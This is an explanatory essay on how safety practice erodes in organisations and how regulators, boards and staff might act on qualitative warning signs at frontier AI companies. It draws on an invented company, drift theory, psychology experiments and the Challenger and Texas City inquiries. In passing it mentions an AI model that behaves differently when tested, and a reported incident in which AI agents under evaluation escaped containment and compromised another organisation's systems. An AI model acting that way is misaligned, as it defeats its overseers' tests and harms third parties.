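# Acting on signs of eroding safety practice before they can be measured

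## What loosening safety practice looks like and why measures miss it

Erosion of safety practice is the gradual loosening of what an organisation does to stay safe, whether or not its written rules change. Sociologists and engineers have studied it for decades in nuclear plants, refineries, airlines and the American space programme. The usual cause is production pressure, which comes from schedules, rivals or investors and makes safety work look like delay. People gradually cut back on that work, mostly for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

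Some researchers now see the same thing in the companies that build the most capable AI systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a company can complete every one of its safety processes and still drift towards disaster. The title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has yet followed.

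Erosion of safety practice at a particular company is hard to prove because people who suspect it usually have only qualitative warning signs. These are observations that suggest erosion but have no agreed measure or threshold. Many concern the company's safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing the tests, their results and the safeguards. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its framework, a company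 typically sets capability thresholds, such as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. It commits to test for them, to guard the model against theft and misuse, and to hold back if the safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

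### Three ways for a rule to stop working

Safety practice can loosen when managers weaken a written rule, when they stop following it without changing it, or when everyone keeps following it after it no longer protects anyone.

Weakened wording in a safety framework is the easiest sign to find, since anyone can compare two versions, but it is hard to interpret. METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for updates, and a company that learns its tests are pointless should drop them. INSAG, the group of nuclear safety experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says removing procedures can help safety, because staff who see no value in a procedure start to work around it, and the habit can spread to vital procedures.

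When practice changes but the written rule doesn't, an outside reader has no revised text to compare with the old one. INSAG warns of the gap between excellent procedures on paper and procedures that staff understand and apply. A rule that people follow to no effect is even harder to spot. Suppose a company requires an expert review before each launch, but the reviewers receive the material only the evening before. The review takes place and somebody files the form, so the record is complete even though the reviewers had little time to study the material.

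### An invented company over four releases

Pellworth, an invented AI company, releases four models in two years. When it launches the first, its framework requires dangerous-capability tests on the final version of the model, and the safety team must approve the launch.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing period | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
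| Safety team's role | Must approve | Must approve, but the chief executive may overrule | Consulted | Consulted after the launch date is public |
| Exceptions to testing rules | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4, on a standard form |
| Required tests completed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Severe incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System card out on launch day | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before the second release, a rival announces a launch date. Pellworth's engineers legitimately save a week by automating part of the testing. The company saves another week by cutting the time set aside for following up odd results. One test runs on a near-final version of the model, and the safety team writes two pages to justify the exception. By the third release, that exception has become a precedent. The company also edits its framework so that the safety team "advises on" launches, and describes the edit as a clarification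 of responsibilities. By the fourth release, a tick box has replaced the written justification, and a tester who wants another week has to explain what it would find.

Nobody at Pellworth has lied, and all the reported indicators are accurate. Yet the company has rewritten its approval rule and routinely suspends its rule on final versions. It still completes its set of tests, but they no longer leave time to investigate anything. The same table could be harmless if automation had replaced all the lost work, because one week of testing might then protect as well as six. You can't tell from the table which is true, so somebody has to ask what the testers no longer do.

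### Why the indicators stay good

Severe accidents are too rare to show whether safety is getting worse. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, points out that where years can pass without a countable event, nobody can compute a meaningful annual rate, and a single accident does not establish a decline. Suppose the chance of a severe accident at each Pellworth release rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The company's chance of getting through four releases without an accident falls only from 99.6% to 96%. It would take about 300 releases in a row without an accident to make the higher risk implausible by the usual statistical standard. Hopkins notes that regulators can sometimes get around the problem by pooling data from a whole industry, but frontier AI has only a few companies, each with a few major releases a year.

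Counting smaller failures helps, but the warning often comes late. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned chemical companies that if they rely on failure data, they make changes only after something has gone wrong, and that chance often decides whether a failure is minor or catastrophic. Its investigators repeatedly met senior managers who had sincerely believed their controls worked. Companies also need to count the right kind of failure. In *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries*, written from the viewpoint of Britain's offshore regulator, Whewell (2012) recalls an oil company's managing director presenting an impressive fall in workplace injuries after a process accident had killed two people. The director conceded that there had been no sign of the accident in the figures.

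HSE recommends pairing such lagging indicators with leading ones, which come from routine checks that people are carrying out key safety tasks as intended. Hopkins distinguishes three kinds of measure: safety activity (such as tests done on schedule), failures found by the company's own testing, and failures in use. Pellworth reports the first kind almost exclusively, and activity counts are the easiest to game. Hopkins argues that once pay or reputation depends on a number, managers have a reason to improve the number itself. If Pellworth rewards managers for closing safety findings within thirty days, they can assign more staff or accept less thorough answers. Understating a failure rate takes some dishonesty, but managers can shorten a training course in good conscience to put more people through it.

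Compliance records share this weakness, since they show that someone performed a step but contain little about how well. HSE observed that audits may be too infrequent to catch rapid change, or may verify that the right systems exist without checking whether they deliver safety. In AI, the measures may also have the wrong subject. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as METR quotes it, calls for measurable risk tiers defined by what a model can do. These tiers don't measure whether safety practice is eroding in the company.

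Measurement is still useful, and HSE, Hopkins and Whewell all want more of it. Hopkins reports that spills and similar releases at BP's Texas City refinery rose from 399 to 607 in the two years to 2004, before the explosion there in 2005. The count was a good indicator and it worsened steadily, but it did not matter to BP. Pellworth could publish its exceptions, or the share of safeguards that fail when testers attack them, and an outsider would learn a good deal. Measures would still miss some warnings. Hopkins says the events that precede major accidents are sometimes so unusual and ill-defined that they cannot serve as indicators, though companies should act on them.

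### Five kinds of qualitative warning sign

Changes to written rules are the most public kind of loosening. The revealing edits are often small, such as replacing "must approve" with "advises on". Timing deserves as much attention as wording, because an edit made just before a launch that the old text would have blocked is more suspicious than the same edit made, with reasons given, when no launch is near.

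A loss of scrutiny suggests erosion, as when the fourth exception gets only a glance although the first was debated. Exceptions alone are weak evidence. Whewell notes that real plants run from their first day with overrides, temporary repairs and deferred maintenance, and that managers have to handle these without concluding that they do not matter. IAEA guidance from 2002 lists repeated requests to regulators for dispensations among the symptoms of an organisation whose resources no longer match its plans. INSAG uses the phrase "to tolerate is to validate" for managers who let such things pass.

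A third kind of sign is that the burden of proof moves onto those who argue for caution, which Barkett and colleagues describe as an effect of production pressure. The shift shows in the questions people ask at a launch meeting. Pellworth's tester is asked what another week of testing would find, which nobody could answer without doing the testing. INSAG suggests looking at what happens to staff who stop work because of a reasonable doubt, and whether senior managers visibly back them.

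Safety practice may also be loosening when people leave or go quiet. The IAEA guidance treats a disproportionate loss of experienced staff as a symptom, especially if the organisation keeps hiring them back as consultants to deal with recurring problems. Departures are an ambiguous sign, since AI researchers also leave for money or to start companies. Silence is harder to observe and may mean more. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes safety culture as what makes it legitimate to raise a risk or refuse to proceed. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, describes how managers who feel threatened by a safety team can exclude it from real decisions and keep it busy tabulating irrelevant counts. The team then stays on the organisation chart, and its output may even rise.

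How managers receive bad news may be the most informative sign, because it affects how the others should be read. If reports of near misses at Pellworth rose from five a year to fifty, safety might have worsened, or staff might have started to trust the reporting system. INSAG expects near misses to outnumber real events by at least ten to one, and cautions regulators against overreacting to an increase. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to watch whether managers investigate the reports or explain them away. Such observations are soft information, which is real but hard to quantify and open to interpretation. Whewell distrusts dashboards that show only green lights ("greens are not always good") and wants companies to reward honest reports of red ones.

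INSAG divides an organisation's decline into five stages: overconfidence, complacency, denial, danger and collapse. It wants the decline noticed by the second stage, or early in the third at the latest. But the first stage consists of good results, praise from independent evaluators and self-satisfaction. The IAEA guidance adds that all the troubled organisations it considered had once ranked among the best performers. It considered only organisations that declined, so this finding doesn't show how many good performers stayed good.

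The same sources also contain reasons to wait until risk can be measured. Woods accepts that the first signs are always uncertain and look strong only in hindsight. The IAEA guidance warns against inferring a poor safety culture from a few symptoms, though it treats many together as a cause for concern. Two assessors with the same information may also disagree, a problem known as noise, and a company accused of a bad culture has no threshold it can show it met. The lists of symptoms grew out of experience with plants that got into trouble, which is weaker support than a test of how often the same symptoms appear in plants that stay safe.

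### What a regulator, a board and an employee can see and do

A regulator sees a company from outside and at intervals, which has some advantages. People within an organisation grow used to its habits, and the IAEA guidance suggests that outsiders more readily notice when its quality assurance team has low standing, or when it is isolated from the rest of the industry or neglects outside reviews. A regulator can also compare companies. Whewell recounts how British inspectors asked senior offshore managers to explain how they monitored major hazards, expected boards to see the data, and shared rough figures on maintenance backlogs to press the poor performers. An AI regulator could similarly ask Pellworth for its exceptions and the history of its approval rule, and interview the testers.

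Such a regulator exercises supervisory judgment, which means it relies on expert opinion as well as rules and ratios. Its legal powers determine whether it can only ask questions or can also order a fix or stop a release. An IAEA working group found that nuclear regulators had lacked criteria for when to act on declining safety management, and that some could not influence senior managers at all. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company, could see more than a visiting inspector but has only the authority that law or a contract provides.

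The board has the widest powers, including delaying a launch, replacing executives and deciding whom the safety team reports to, but its information is the most filtered because most of it comes from the managers it supervises. Directors can correct for this by asking to see exceptions and disagreements, and by meeting the head of safety alone. Woods recommends giving the safety team its own funding and leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command, while involving the team in everyday decisions such as granting waivers. Woods admits that these aims conflict, because a team that shares in daily decisions finds it harder to stay independent of them. Boards can also use pay. Companies already make consequential judgments about people without a measure, and Hopkins sees no need for executives' safety goals to be quantifiable. Hopkins describes a chief executive who graded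 each subordinate's objectives on a four-step scale from "meets most" to "exceeds all" and tied pay to the grade.

Employees see the work directly. A tester knows whether anyone followed up odd results and who stopped objecting in meetings, but may know only one team and cannot easily tell whether a lapse is local or general. Staff can object in writing, ask for a written answer, report near misses, or decline to sign. They can also go to the board, or go outside the company at some legal and personal risk. Barkett and colleagues want companies to give these objections formal standing, require a reply, and let staff escalate them past managers who are under pressure to ship. Even without such a system, a dated note from Pellworth's tester listing the results that nobody had time to investigate would give a director or an inspector something specific to ask about.

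## Why gradual loosening goes unnoticed: theory and experiments

People are often slow to notice that safety practice is loosening where they work, even though they attend the meetings and read the reports. Since the 1970s, sociologists and engineers have explained this in several ways, mostly by reconstructing what organisations did in the years before a disaster. Psychologists later tried to reproduce parts of the process in the laboratory, but one of their best-known experiments has not held up.

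### From incubation to drift

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied what happens before unintended disasters. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three of them, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. In Turner's account, an organisation begins with beliefs about its hazards, and with precautions that suit those beliefs well enough. Events that don't fit these beliefs then accumulate for months or years, while people overlook or fail to understand them. Turner called this the incubation period. It ends when a triggering event, often a small one, exposes the accumulated problems all at once. People revise their beliefs about the hazard only after the rescue work and the inquiry.

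Chris Ansell's essay *Disaster Incubation* lists Turner's five reasons why warning information does no good while it accumulates. The information may be completely unknown. Someone may note it without appreciating its importance, as when a tester at Pellworth logs an odd result and moves on. Several people may each hold a piece that nobody puts together, or staff may keep bad news from senior managers. Finally, the organisation may have no category for it. For example, Pellworth's exception form could have a box for skipped tests but none for results that nobody understood.

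Turner also found that organisations dismissed complaints from outsiders and were distracted by decoys. A decoy is a real but lesser problem that absorbs attention and leaves people feeling that they have dealt with the danger. For example, an AI company might spend months stopping its model from insulting users while nobody follows up hints that the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

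According to UNESP's teaching slides, *A incubação dos desastres*, Turner and Nick Pidgeon later defined a disaster as involving the collapse of precautions that people had until then accepted as adequate. An inspector who asks during the incubation period whether staff are taking the accepted precautions may therefore be told, truthfully, that they are.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a case in which people had noticed the warning. NASA's engineers and contractors recorded damage to the space shuttle's booster seals for years before the loss of *Challenger*. Vaughan found that they repeatedly followed the same steps. A sign of possible danger appeared, the engineers formally acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became the starting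 point for the next review. Each round was orderly and well documented, but over many rounds the group came to accept damage that would once have alarmed it. Pellworth's tests on near-final models similarly went from a carefully justified exception to a precedent.

Vaughan's account does not depend on anyone knowingly doing wrong. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator", a manager who weighs the gain from breaking a safety rule against the likely consequences. A regulator has to know which of the two it faces, because heavier fines give a calculator more reason to comply but have much less effect on a group that sincerely believes it has shown the launch to be safe.

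Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, focused on what pushes practice in one direction. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, an unbearable workload, and the limit of safe operation. No procedure settles every detail, so people have considerable freedom within this space and keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. But managers press for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so work moves away from the financial and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary, which is usually the hardest to see. Rasmussen found this pattern in court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and rejected the idea that independent errors had happened to coincide.

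Layers of protection hide gradual loosening. Organisations with serious hazards build several defences so that a single failure does no harm, which also means that someone who skips one defence sees no effect. Suppose three teams at Pellworth check each model, and each independently catches 90% of dangerous faults. One fault in a thousand gets past all three. A team that trims its check until it catches only half can correctly reason that the other two still catch 99%, but if all three teams trim their checks this way, one fault in eight gets through. No team has seen anything go wrong in the meantime. Rasmussen concluded that such defences tend to decay wherever pressure on costs dominates. If so, removing the particular trigger of an accident would only leave another trigger to cause it later.

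Rasmussen also observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule". Some gap between procedure and practice is therefore normal, and after an accident an investigator can nearly always find somebody who broke a rule. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking is better evidence about erosion of safety practice than the fact that it exists.

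Rasmussen thought little of wider safety margins as a remedy, because people adapt and use them up. Safety culture campaigns do counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while someone keeps them going. Rasmussen preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. An AI company would find this advice harder to follow, because nobody can yet say with confidence where the boundary lies. Rasmussen also wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", and people who want to wait for measurable risk could fairly quote that line. But the passage it comes from is about "observation or measurement", so it also supports sending someone to look.

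Sidney Dekker, a writer on safety in aviation and other industries, developed the idea further in *Drift into Failure* (2011). In Dekker's account, scarcity and competition press an organisation to do more with less, and it responds in steps so small that each seems hardly different from the last. Each step that succeeds becomes the base for the next. Early choices can matter far more than anyone expected, and the technology may behave in ways its designers didn't foresee. Dekker adds that the bodies meant to stop the process often contribute to it. For example, a review board that approves a small departure gives it legitimacy.

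### Where the theories disagree

Turner treats the problem largely as one of information, so the natural remedy is to get scattered warnings to someone who can put them together. That would not have been enough for Vaughan's engineers, who shared the data and had agreed on a reassuring interpretation. They needed someone who had not sat through the earlier reviews to look at it. Rasmussen's theory suggests looking first at budgets, deadlines and workloads, because these show which way practice will move before it has moved far. Dekker is the most sceptical about looking for a fault at all. According to Ansell, he criticised Turner as too "Newtonian", meaning too attached to finding the broken component, when every component may be working as intended.

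In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued, by contrast, that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. He thought good management couldn't remove this danger, so society should redesign such systems or give them up. On this view, a company with an excellent safety culture could still have a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would not prove that its practice had eroded. Perrow's argument is compatible with the others, since a system can be both inherently dangerous and badly run, but it limits what a regulator can hope to achieve by spotting erosion early.

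All these theories have the same weakness as the nuclear industry's lists of symptoms, because their authors worked mainly backwards from failures. Dekker's version is especially hard to refute, because it doesn't require any single step to have been wrong at the time. Barkett and colleagues cite Sedlar and others' review of thirty-three studies, which found evidence of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. That makes it more plausible that AI companies are subject to it too. But if researchers find it in every industry they examine, then finding it in one company is little help in judging how close that company is to disaster.

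### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from this literature and argue that all of them operate in the leading AI companies. The first is production pressure, which in AI comes from commercial rivals and from the contest between the United States and China. They give weak evidence for their claim that this pressure has already shifted the burden of proof in AI companies, as it did at NASA. The works they cite include a 2014 book on superintelligence, a mathematical model of an AI race and an essay on the rhetoric of racing, none of which documents what people at AI companies say in launch meetings.

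False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, staff take this as confirmation of both the model and the tests. They then start from a more relaxed baseline with the next, more capable model. An uneventful release is very weak evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the inference logically invalid. If a Pellworth director starts out thinking a one-in-a-thousand and a one-in-a-hundred risk per release equally likely, four quiet releases should raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to 51%. The danger is that people feel much more reassured than that. Barkett and colleagues point to a July 2026 incident, described by OpenAI, in which AI agents still under evaluation broke out of containment and compromised another organisation's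 live systems.

Vaughan's term *structural secrecy* describes how the division of labour keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, without anybody hiding it. In AI companies, safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different documents. Testers who record a dangerous finding may have no power to change the launch. For this claim, Barkett and colleagues rely on public statements by researchers who left. This evidence is more direct than their evidence for production pressure, but it comes from people unhappy enough to leave.

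The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. In older industries, a regulator and the companies it supervises gradually come to trust each other too much, as when Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. AI companies mostly define, run and enforce their own safety tests, and the expertise needed to check those tests accumulates inside the companies. The word "erosion" fits aviation better than AI, because the aviation regulator lost some of the independence it had, while AI regulators are still trying to acquire the knowledge that would make them independent. In both cases, the company's own judgment largely takes the place of an outside check.

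Barkett and colleagues acknowledge limits to their case. They have no conclusive evidence, because the full record of normalization exists only after the failure it leads to. Their three historical cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Departures by safety researchers and revisions to safety policies fit their theory, but they also fit a company that is learning under difficult conditions. They propose comparing the revisions with events to tell the two apart. The shuttle comparison is also inexact, because an inspector could measure the wear on a seal, while people looking at an AI model often can't tell an anomaly from normal behaviour.

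Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. The companies employ large safety teams, and some publicise the dangers. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness doesn't help while the organisational structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Their concession deserves some weight, because someone who knows the phrase "normalization of deviance" can use it in a meeting and colleagues will understand the accusation. But a company that constantly talks about safety may find it harder to believe that its own practice is slipping.

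Some of Barkett and colleagues' proposals require no measure of erosion. In a pre-mortem, a team preparing a launch imagines that it has failed and writes down the decisions that could have caused the failure. This reveals risks that people had been accepting silently. For staged releases, they want each stage to require fresh evidence of safety. A company that goes ahead with a release unless somebody proves a danger has made the reversed burden of proof part of its procedure.

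### Experiments on small steps, near misses and speaking up

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people who check others' work will accept a gradual change that they would reject if it happened all at once. In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at 16 pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and approved or rejected each estimate. To approve one, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. For one group, the estimates were correct for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round eleven. Both groups saw the same estimates from then on.

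The payments put participants in something like the position of an auditor whose client pays the fee. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 for a bad approval. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents, while the average penalty for a bad approval was 50 cents. Over the last six rounds, the gradual group reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. In a second study, 74 people judged twelve rounds and then estimated the money themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, so the slow rise may have altered their perception as well as their willingness to approve.

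These results can no longer be treated as evidence. Bazerman took part in a direct replication of one of the studies, and it failed. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote, "I have lost faith in the paper's claims", on Many Co-Authors, a website on the data behind papers that Francesca Gino co-authored. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of repeated experiments, also lists the paper with one failed replication. *Data Falsificada (Part 4)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) completed a blog series that set out evidence of fraud in four other papers Gino co-authored. Gino denies wrongdoing (Ethics Unwrapped, *Learning from an Academic Scandal*). Discounting these results removes what had looked like the most direct experimental evidence that people fail to notice gradual decline, though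 it doesn't show that they do notice it.

Experiments on people's own cheating have produced mixed results. Welsh and colleagues gave 73 students maths problems and varied the reward for each correct answer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Some students could earn $2.50 an answer throughout, some earned nothing until the last round, and for others the reward rose in steps from 25 cents. Welsh and colleagues concluded that minor misdeeds had led to larger ones. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments in which repeated small transgressions could turn into continuous cheating. This was more likely when change was gradual and less likely when people's attention was drawn to their own self-interested acts. But in the four experiments of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, people were more likely to commit severe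 corruption when the chance came right away than when they had first committed minor forms.

These later studies all concern people's own behaviour, whereas a regulator or director has to judge someone else's. Experiments have therefore not settled whether observers find a series of small steps harder to notice than one large change. It is still worth comparing Pellworth's current testing with its testing from two years ago as well as with that for its last release, because when a change comes in small steps, the testing for any two consecutive releases looks much the same, however alert the observer is.

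The experimental evidence on near misses is stronger, although much of it comes from the same few researchers. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one whose mission failed. Such ratings would give a manager who had narrowly avoided disaster no indication that anything needed to change.

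In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had people choose between a safer and a riskier option in a simulated mission. Everyone received data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers distinguish the risk people can calculate from the risk they feel, and it was the felt risk that had dropped, even though surviving a gamble with known odds is no reason to think the odds have improved.

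The wording of a near miss also seems to matter. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect. This suggests an easy precaution for AI companies. When a fault does no harm, staff could state in the incident report what prevented the harm, and if it was luck, the company should not record the event as a success for its safeguards.

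Even people who notice a problem may not report it. In 2012 the psychologists Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange described an experiment in which a researcher told 149 people, one at a time, about a distressing study of sensory deprivation and asked them to write an enthusiastic message urging other students to take part. Participants could comply with this unethical request, refuse, or report the researcher to an ethics committee. 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported the researcher. When the psychologists described the situation to another 138 people, only 4% said they would comply and almost two thirds said they would report it. Companies that ask staff whether they would report a safety problem should expect many more to say yes than would actually do it.

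The experimenters found no significant personality differences between those who complied and those who didn't, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 9% of 149 people is only about 13. *Dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) used the same kind of set-up again, but it was not an independent check, because two of the original three researchers ran it. The rate of obedience also depends heavily on the task. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30% of people went through with an order to make increasingly hostile comments to somebody who kept failing a test. The 9% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of AI staff who would report a dangerous shortcut.

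Tasks like these leave out most of what the theories describe. A session lasts about an hour, among strangers, with little money at stake, and the experimenter knows the right answer. At an AI company, nobody knows exactly how much testing is enough, and the standard changes over years of meetings with colleagues whom people like and depend on. The higher stakes could strengthen or weaken the bias, since a tester may fear for their career but also care a great deal about the people a model could hurt. Experiments can show that a certain bias is possible, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how many companies' safety practices are eroding, as a share of the total, or how reliably a particular sign points to erosion.

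### Deciding on an uncertain sign

A regulator that has neither figure can still reason with rough guesses, as long as it states them. Suppose it thinks at first that safety practice is seriously eroding at one AI company in ten. It then learns that exceptions to the testing rules have become routine at one company. Assume that this happens at 40% of companies where safety practice is eroding and 10% of those where it is sound, which makes the sign four times as likely where there is erosion.

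Among a thousand such companies, 100 would be eroding and 900 would be sound. The sign would appear at 40 of the eroding companies and 90 of the sound ones, so a company that shows it has a 40 in 130 chance of eroding, or 31%. A second sign of equal strength that arises independently, such as managers punishing a tester for bringing bad news, would appear at 16 of those 40 eroding companies and 9 of those 90 sound ones. A company with both signs therefore has a 16 in 25 chance of eroding, or 64%. The regulator can do the same calculation faster with odds, starting at 1 to 9 and multiplying by four for each sign, which gives 4 to 9 and then 16 to 9.

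Whether to act also depends on the size of the possible losses. Suppose uncorrected erosion causes a loss of 100, in some common unit. An inquiry causes a loss of 3 and, if there is erosion, prevents 20 of the loss from it. Halting the company's releases causes a loss of 40 and prevents 90. If *p* is the chance of erosion, the expected loss is 100*p* for doing nothing, 3 + 80*p* for an inquiry and 40 + 10*p* for a halt.

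| What the regulator has seen | Chance of erosion | Do nothing | Inquiry | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular sign yet | 10% | **10** | 11 | 41 |
| One sign | 31% | 31 | **28** | 43 |
| Two independent signs | 64% | 64 | 54 | **46** |

The inquiry is worthwhile once 20*p* exceeds 3, which happens when *p* passes 15%. The halt becomes better than the inquiry when 40 + 10*p* drops below 3 + 80*p*, at about 53%. So a single ambiguous sign can justify asking questions even when the probability is far too low to justify stopping a release. If anything, the example undervalues the inquiry, because it leaves out what the regulator would learn, including whether a halt is necessary.

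The jump to 64% depends on the signs being independent. Suppose Pellworth merges its testers into the product group. Several experienced testers leave, and exceptions multiply while their replacements learn the job. One reorganisation produced both signs, and sound companies reorganise too. Suppose also that the second sign follows the first nine times in ten, at eroding and sound companies alike. Then 36 eroding companies and 81 sound ones show both, and the chance of erosion is 36 in 117, which is still 31%. A regulator that counted the signs separately would order a halt with an expected cost of 43, when an inquiry would have cost 28. It would make the same mistake if it counted two newspaper stories separately when both rely on the same former employee.

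The starting guess matters just as much. An official who began at 3% would reach only 11% after one sign and leave the company alone, while a colleague who began at 25% would reach 57% and want a halt. Both have the same information and reason correctly from it. This is a strong argument for waiting until the risk can be measured, since a company's treatment shouldn't depend on which official handles its case. But waiting also relies on a guess, because with these costs it makes sense only if the official thinks the chance of erosion is below 15%.

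Starting small is also fairer to the companies. Of the 130 companies with one sign, 90 are sound, so more than two thirds of the inquiries would burden companies that had done nothing wrong. That may be tolerable at a cost of 3, but much less so at a cost of 40. A company without the first sign can't be assumed sound either, because 60 of the 100 eroding companies in this example don't show it. Its chance of erosion is still about 7%.

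The company would calculate differently, because much of the damage from an AI accident would fall on other people. If Pellworth expected to bear 30% of the damage but the whole cost of any inquiry or halt, an inquiry would be worthwhile only if the chance of erosion were above 50%, and a halt would never be worthwhile. Its managers could see the same single sign, agree that the chance of erosion was 31%, and honestly conclude that they had no reason to investigate.

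## What accident inquiries found about ignored signs

Accident inquiries give the most detailed evidence of how safety practice erodes, because investigators can read internal memos and question the people who wrote them. Before each of the four disasters below, someone saw a sign of danger and reported it.

### Challenger and the damage that became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the first sign came more than eight years earlier. In a 1977 test by the contractor, Morton Thiokol, pressure opened the joint, though the designers had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, wrote that leaving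 the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos for a superior to sign, one of which warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", but the Commission found no reply to either.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center neither logged the damage in its problem-tracking system nor raised it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the second ring might fail as a backup. Three months later, a week before a launch, NASA headquarters waived its rule requiring a backup. Managers still assumed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

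After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test, and NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%. Then a ring on an April 1985 flight lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a formal launch constraint, which is supposed to hold up flights until engineers resolve a problem or can explain why it won't recur, but he then waived it six times in a row.

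One of the safety checks was making the damage more common. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to test the seals, and this blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from hot gas. NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two steps, from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, and the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Witnesses from both organisations told the Presidential Commission that they had known higher pressure could do this, but had accepted it because a stronger test gave more assurance that the rings had sealed.

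Senior officials could have grounded the shuttle, but much of the bad news never reached them. After a launch at 53°F in January 1985, the coldest until then, an 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The version for headquarters was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. In August, headquarters got a detailed briefing, which the Commission thought should have led to a fix before the next flight. But the briefing also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed certain checks.

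Thiokol's engineers were more alarmed. Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice president of engineering in July 1985 that they could lose a flight. Robert Ebeling, a manager there, began an October report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" Yet in December, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed five days before the launch, which Mulloy later called an error. The Commission found that the officials who approved the launch did not know the joint's recent history, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed flying after their managers had given in.

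### Texas City's falling injury rate

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP had ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries after merging with Amoco in the late 1990s, when much of the equipment at Texas City was already in disrepair. In late 2004, BP's refinery executives set a "challenge" to cut another 25%, as EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports.

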